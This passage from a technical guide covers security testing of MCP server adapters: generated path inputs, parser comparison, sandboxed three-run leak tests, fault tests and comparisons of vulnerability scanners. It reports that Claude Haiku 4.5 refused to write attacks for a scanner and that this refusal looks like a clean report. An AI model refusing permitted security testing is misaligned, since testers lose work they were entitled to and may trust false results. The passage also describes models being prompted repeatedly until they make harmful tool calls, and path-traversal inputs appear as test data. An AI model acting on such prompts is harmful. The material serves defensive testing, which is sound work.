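A table of test cases can catch only what it defines as failure. *Codebase-Memory* (Vogel, Meyer-Eschenbach et al., 2026) describes an MCP server that indexes source code so that agents can query its structure. Every commit must pass automated checks, one of which sends the server 23 hostile messages, including broken JSON, oversized inputs, database and shell commands, path traversals and text patterns that can make a search run almost forever. The stated rule is that no message may cause a crash or a hang, so the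 check would pass even if a path traversal returned a private file.

The project has other defences against that leak, including a containment check in the code. Its release process also checks for other kinds of failure. On Linux, a monitor records every connection during a test session and permits only the local machine, name lookups and GitHub's release service. The monitor would detect a server that sent code to an unapproved remote address, but not one that contacted another program on the same machine. A trial installation checks that the installer doesn't write to directories such as the one for SSH keys. Vogel and colleagues don't report what any of these checks have caught, so the paper is more useful as a list of ideas than as evidence that they work.

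### Generated inputs

An author can list only the requests that come to mind. Property-based testing generates many more and checks the same property for each. This example uses Hypothesis, a Python library for the purpose:

```python
PARTS = ["..", ".", "", "src", "docs", "build", "notes.md", "plan.md",
         "app", "app-archive", "payroll", "staff.csv"]
paths = st.lists(st.sampled_from(PARTS), min_size=1, max_size=5).map("/".join)

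@settings(max_examples=10_000, deadline=None)
@given(paths)
def test_read_stays_inside(path):
    reply = call("read_file", {"path": path})
    assert not any(secret in reply for secret in PLANTED)
```

The names match real files, directories and links in and around the test workspace. The empty string produces absolute paths, double slashes and trailing slashes. When a path fails, Hypothesis looks for a shorter one that also fails, which makes the cause easier to see.

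It is tempting to read 10,000 passes as near-proof of safety. Suppose that a random input breaks the property with probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent inputs all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is high enough to make this chance less than 5%, a clean run is good evidence against it. The boundary is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For *n* = 10,000, this gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, but only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs.

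An attacker chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. An adapter with the string-prefix flaw accepts the sibling directory `/srv/ws/app-archive`. If the generator chose each character evenly from 64 common ones, only about one path in 69 billion would begin with `../app`, so the adapter would almost certainly pass all 10,000 tests. Its failure rate on randomly generated inputs would be far below 0.03%, but an attacker could still reach the sibling directory with one chosen path.

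Building paths from meaningful names improves the odds much more than running longer does. If a generator drew three names at a time, evenly and independently, from the 12 in the code above, it would produce `../app-archive/plan.md` once in 1,728 attempts on average. In 10,000 attempts, the path would appear about six times, and the chance of missing it would be about 0.3%. This depends on the tester including a sibling with a shared prefix in the list. Hypothesis avoids repeats and steers its choices, so the 3/*n* formula is only a rough guide to its results.

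Fuzzing is a related method that alters valid messages at random, for example by cutting them short, repeating parts or changing bytes. It suits parsers, which often fail by crashing, hanging or using too much memory. A fuzz test of an adapter should also fail if an altered message passes validation with a field that the schema doesn't declare.

### Comparing parsers

Differential testing gives the same input to two or more programs and looks for disagreement, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. It suits the rules for repeated keys and exact field names. The test sends identical bytes to the gateway's parser, the SDK and a strict parser in another language, then compares the resulting objects. Useful inputs include a repeated `paths` field, `Paths` with a capital, a field name followed by a null character, and 9007199254740993, an integer too large for some parsers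 to store exactly.

The test fails if the program that checks a message and the program that acts on it get different values from it, even when each value looks harmless. The test passes if both programs refuse the message.

The same method works for destinations. For URLs, the test compares the host that the check approved with the host that the client contacts. For paths on Linux, it can compare the adapter's result with the result of calling `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. Any file that the adapter returns but the kernel refuses to open needs an explanation. A few differences will be legitimate, such as an absolute symbolic link that leads back into the workspace. Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both may use the same library and therefore have the same bugs.

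### Sequences of calls

Some flaws appear only over a sequence of calls, such as creating a repository in a directory that contains a private key, staging the key and then displaying it. Testing each tool from a fresh start wouldn't find these flaws.

Short sequences of calls are few enough to test exhaustively. Six tools give 216 ordered sequences of three calls, before counting different arguments. After each call, the test checks the properties again along with anything that other tools rely on: the repository's location, the addresses of its remotes, the contents of `.git/config`, and the hashes of files outside the workspace. A test that checks only at the end may miss a change that a later call hides.

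The test also needs hostile replies from outside services. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a server that fetches security reports from a website and passes part of each reply to `eval`, a function that runs text as code. The caller supplies only the name of a report, so a test that varied the arguments but used the real website would probably miss this flaw. A fake website or repository host can return unexpected types, extra fields and text that resembles code. The test fails if any of this text runs, or if it reaches a command, path or address in a later call without being checked again.

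### Three runs of one sequence

*My Credentials, Please* tests for file leaks with a system called MCP-FSD. For each tool, MCP-FSD estimates the smallest set of files that the tool needs, using its launch settings, schema, description and code. It plants a fake credential outside that set and then makes three runs. To confirm a flaw, all three must give the result in the last column:

| Call | Sandbox | Result |
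|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Off | The response contains the planted secret |
| Benign | On | The call works and the sandbox blocks nothing |
| Malicious | On | The response does not contain the secret |

The benign run checks that the adapter still works in the sandbox, because a sandbox too strict for the adapter to work at all would also keep the secret from leaking. MCP-FSD resets the files between runs and repeats the same malicious call, so the sandbox is the only difference between the two malicious runs.

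To apply the method to `stage_files`, suppose the host adds a tool called `show_staged`, which returns the changes that the next commit would contain. The sandbox allows read and write access to the workspace and git's data directory, and read-only access to the program's libraries. The secret is in `/srv/ws/payroll/staff.csv`, outside all of these.

| Run | Calls | Flawed adapter | Correct adapter |
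|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, sandbox off | `stage_files` with `../payroll/staff.csv`, then `show_staged` | The diff contains the secret | Refuses to stage the file, and the diff is empty |
| Benign, sandbox on | `stage_files` with `src/dates.py`, then `show_staged` | The diff shows the date fix | The diff shows the date fix |
| Malicious, sandbox on | The same calls as with the sandbox off | The operating system denies access | Refuses to stage the file, and the diff is empty |

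The researchers got the results in the "flawed" column when they replayed this sequence on the unpatched `git_add`.

An adapter author wants results that match the "correct" column. But a correct adapter rejects the path before it reaches the operating system, so the malicious run with the sandbox on doesn't test the sandbox. To test it, the author can remove the containment check from a private copy of the adapter and repeat the run. The operating system should then deny access.

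### What the MCP-FSD figures count

The study's figures use several units, and it is easy to mistake one for another:

| Stage | Count | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue from nine registries | 21,097 | Listings |
| Local open-source servers chosen for measurement | 7,222 | Servers |
| Triaged | 4,806 | Servers |
| Static analysis gave a result | 4,292 | Servers |
| Flagged by static analysis | 2,818 | Servers |
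| Findings in the flagged servers | 10,304 | Places in the code |
| Confirmed by dynamic tests | 150 | Pairs of a tool and a sandbox policy |
| Reported to maintainers | 13 | Reports, which can cover several tools |

Static analysis flagged 66% of the servers for which it gave a result, but a flag means only that a model detected a suspicious pattern in the code. Dividing the 150 confirmed cases by 2,818 doesn't give a rate, because the first number counts tools and the second counts servers. The paper also doesn't report how many candidates went through the three runs. Another of its headline figures is that 787 of the triaged servers (16.4%) can access files although their category suggests otherwise, but this includes servers with an innocent reason, such as saving their own notes.

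Of the 150 cases, 144 needed only a plain path. The other six needed the path inside a valid file, such as a Word document, because the tool parsed its input first. In 38 cases the code already contained a check, and a plain path got past 32 of those. A short table of refused paths would probably have caught most of the 150, though plain paths are also what such a system finds most easily. The evidence was the planted secret itself in 136 cases, and signs such as a written file or a change in the response in the other 14.

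A case counted as confirmed only if the sandbox stopped it, so the sandbox's perfect record on these cases doesn't measure how often sandboxes succeed.

The study has other limits:

- Nobody measured how accurate the estimated boundaries are. If a boundary is too narrow, legitimate access looks like a flaw, and if it is too wide, a real flaw disappears. Checks of two classifiers against about 300 hand-labelled examples each gave precision of 95% or more, but they don't test the boundaries.
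- Coverage is selective. The servers had to install and run locally, and 97% of those left after measurement use Node.js or Python. One registry supplied 84% of the servers that started.
- Language models supplied the triage labels, the static findings and the first drafts of the boundaries, and their errors carry over into the results.
- The tests look mainly for disclosure, not for unauthorised changes. In a separate example, a project ID led a server called `mcp-architect` to write a file outside its storage directory. Detecting that required looking at the disk, since the response needn't contain any file contents.

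The paper is also unclear about whether its 13 reports include the two CVEs in Anthropic's git server. Its abstract includes them, but its introduction calls the 13 "additional". The advisory for one of those CVEs credits someone else with the first report.

### Races and failures

A race test can swap a file for a link in a loop while the adapter reads it, but it only finds the flaw if a swap happens to land between the check and the use. If one attempt in 10,000 does, the 3/*n* formula gives about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw. A more reliable test adds a pause between the check and the open call in a test build, makes the swap during the pause, and then lets the adapter continue. The test fails if the response contains the planted secret or if an outside file changes. An adapter that opens files through a directory handle has no such gap in its own code where a pause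 could go, so the loop is still useful there. The loop should swap directories higher in the path as well as the file.

The other races need similar tests. A test name server can return a public address for the first lookup and 127.0.0.1 for the second, while a listener on 127.0.0.1 records any connection. The approval test amends the commit after the developer approves it but before the push. The adapter must publish the approved commit or nothing.

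Fault tests make each of the adapter's dependencies fail in turn. The bug in Anthropic's filesystem server that turned a refusal into permission was in an error handler, which ordinary tests may never run.

| Fault | Correct result | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving a path returns an unexpected error | The adapter refuses the call | The file opens |
| The kernel lacks `openat2` | The adapter does not start | It uses an ordinary `open` instead |
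| Git stops halfway through staging | The staged files are as before, and the next call works | Some of the files are staged |
| The connection drops after the host creates a pull request | A retry finds the existing pull request | A second one appears |
| The credential broker returns a detailed error | The model gets a general message | A token appears in the response or the log |
| The log is full | The adapter refuses to publish | A pull request appears with no record |

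### The installed version

A release that passes all these tests doesn't help someone who is still running an older copy. Trovato (2026), in *How to Actually Patch CVE-2025-68145*, lists five ways to install Anthropic's git server, each with its own update procedure. The recommended one, `uvx`, downloads a package on first use and caches it. A developer who first used it before the December 2025 fixes would probably still have been running the flawed version in January. Clearing the cache doesn't help if the developer also installed the server permanently, because `uvx` then uses that copy. When Trovato last updated the guide, on 23 January 2026, the official Docker image was still at version 0.6.2, from around June 2025.

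The guide's minimum version, 2025.12.18, fixes the three earlier flaws but lacks the later fix to `git_add`, which requires 2026.1.14. Its instructions for building a new Docker image also omit the quotation marks around `mcp-server-git>=2025.12.18`. The shell therefore treats `>` as an instruction to send output to a file, and the installer never receives the minimum version. It normally installs the latest release anyway, but it could install an older one.

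The git server has no option that prints its version, so the user has to check the package manager, which may list a different copy from the one the host starts. It is therefore better to test behaviour as well. The tester starts the adapter with the exact command in the host's configuration, under the same account and sandbox, and runs the tables of accepted and refused requests. A harmless target such as `--stat` is enough to test for the option injection in `git_diff`. The fixed version refuses it, while the flawed one returns a summary of changes.

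Remote adapters can change without the user doing anything. Padilla notes that a live server may differ from its public source code in its version, its settings and the software around it. One measurement confirmed 464 servers, and 41.6% of them had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that operators deploy servers without security review, though short-lived demonstrations would produce the same pattern. Either way, a test of a remote adapter goes out of date quickly, so the host should repeat it on a schedule.

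### What static analysis, fuzzing and manual review find

Static analysis examines code without running it. Each method has different blind spots:

| Method | Finds best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | An argument that reaches a dangerous operation, even in rarely used code | Rules the author never wrote down, unusual program structure, settings on the user's machine |
| Fuzzing and other live tests | Flaws with a visible effect, whichever component causes them | Rare inputs, and effects that nobody monitors |
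| Manual review | Missing rules, and code that contradicts its documentation | Code that nobody has time to read, and surprises in libraries or the operating system |

Hou and colleagues tested five scanners on 32 known flaws in MCP servers. CodeQL found one, Semgrep eight, Snyk Code ten and MCPScan eleven. Their own scanner, MCP-BiFlow, found 30. Semgrep detected both flaws in Anthropic's filesystem server but none of the four in its git server, and CodeQL detected none of the six. General scanners often miss the point where a tool call enters the program, because servers register their tools in many ways. Similarly, the scanner in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) can't extract tools that a program adds from a list in a loop.

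The figure of 30 probably overstates the scanner's performance, since the same team built it and chose the cases. The test also contained no safe servers, so it can't be used to measure how often MCP-BiFlow raises false alarms. Its results on 15,452 public repositories give a better idea of how much manual review it requires. It produced 549 groups of warnings, from which reviewers confirmed 118 flaws. In a first pass, they rejected 216 groups, most often because the caller didn't control the destination of a request (122) or the configuration determined it (53). In another 21, existing validation made the command safe.

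One confirmed flaw was in a text editor that placed a directory's path in a shell command after checking only that the path was absolute. Static analysis is good at finding this kind of flaw, because the tool looks harmless from outside. But 111 of the 118 flaws involve running code and none is a path traversal, although MCP-FSD confirmed well over a hundred file leaks in a similar population. A scanner that reports no flaws of one kind may be poor at finding them.

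Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, combine static analysis with live tests. Static analysis finds a suspicious path through the code, and a language model then writes and revises prompts until another model makes the harmful call. They compared their system with two scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that experts had judged safe:

| System | Method | Vulnerable servers missed | Safe servers flagged |
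|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | Agents probe the running server | 63.8% | 43.1% |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | A model and rules examine descriptions and settings | 73.1% | 24.6% |
| VIPER-MCP | Static analysis, then live tests | 7.7% | 0% |

VIPER-MCP had a large advantage because it had itself discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If all ten of its misses were among the other 63, it missed 16% of those. Zero false alarms on only 130 safe servers is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.3%, by the same arithmetic as before. Combining methods does seem to matter, since the share of missed servers rose to 34.6% without the step that links each static warning to a particular tool.

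The study also gives a good reason to send test calls straight to the adapter. The models often repaired hostile arguments before passing them on. In one case a model replaced a path with an ordinary project number, and in another it escaped the characters that made a command dangerous. Sun and colleagues needed five and eight rounds of rewording to produce a visible effect. A tester who tested the adapter only once through a model would have missed the flaw.

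Models can also refuse to help with testing. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and judged the attacks, the system triggered flaws in at most two of the 130 servers, compared with up to 88 for GPT-5.4-mini. A refusal can look like a clean report, so anyone who uses a model-based scanner should first confirm that it finds a known flaw.

A live test can flag a vulnerable server without detecting its vulnerability. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard ran their tool on nine deliberately vulnerable servers in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026). Static patterns flagged only two, because they supported only Python and the other seven servers used JavaScript. Live tests with operating-system monitoring flagged all nine. However, five servers with different problems, including outdated packages and a misleading name, got the same risk score of 60.7. The monitor may have been reacting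 to something that all five do when they run, and the test can't rule this out because it included no safe server.

None of these evaluations measures how many flaws a human reviewer misses. Reviewers are needed to sort a scanner's warnings, and they can find faults that leave no suspicious pattern, such as the missing comparison that Cyata noticed in the git server. Faults inside a library, like the one behind the `git_add` flaw, are harder for them to see. For a small adapter, it makes sense to have a person compare the rules with the code, use static analysis to find operations that the person missed, and spend most of the remaining time on live tests with planted secrets.

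### Release checklist

- Each rule has a property, and at least one test fails when the author removes the check behind it.
- The table of refused requests covers every published flaw in this adapter and in similar ones.
- Refused calls change no files and open no connections.
- Generated paths include siblings with a shared prefix, links to files and directories, and trailing slashes.
- No planted secret appears in a response, a log, an outgoing request or git's database.
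- The gateway, SDK and adapter read the same values from every message that they accept.
- All short sequences of calls leave the repository's location, remotes and configuration as the host set them.
- Race and fault tests end in a refusal or a complete operation.
- A named person has read the containment and credential code, and has recorded a reason for each dismissed scanner warning.
- The build uses patched versions of the language runtime and libraries.
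- The tables pass on a fresh installation and on an upgraded one, for every supported way to install the adapter, with the host's real start command.
- The release notes give the lowest version that fixes all known flaws, and explain how to clear cached copies and replace old container images.
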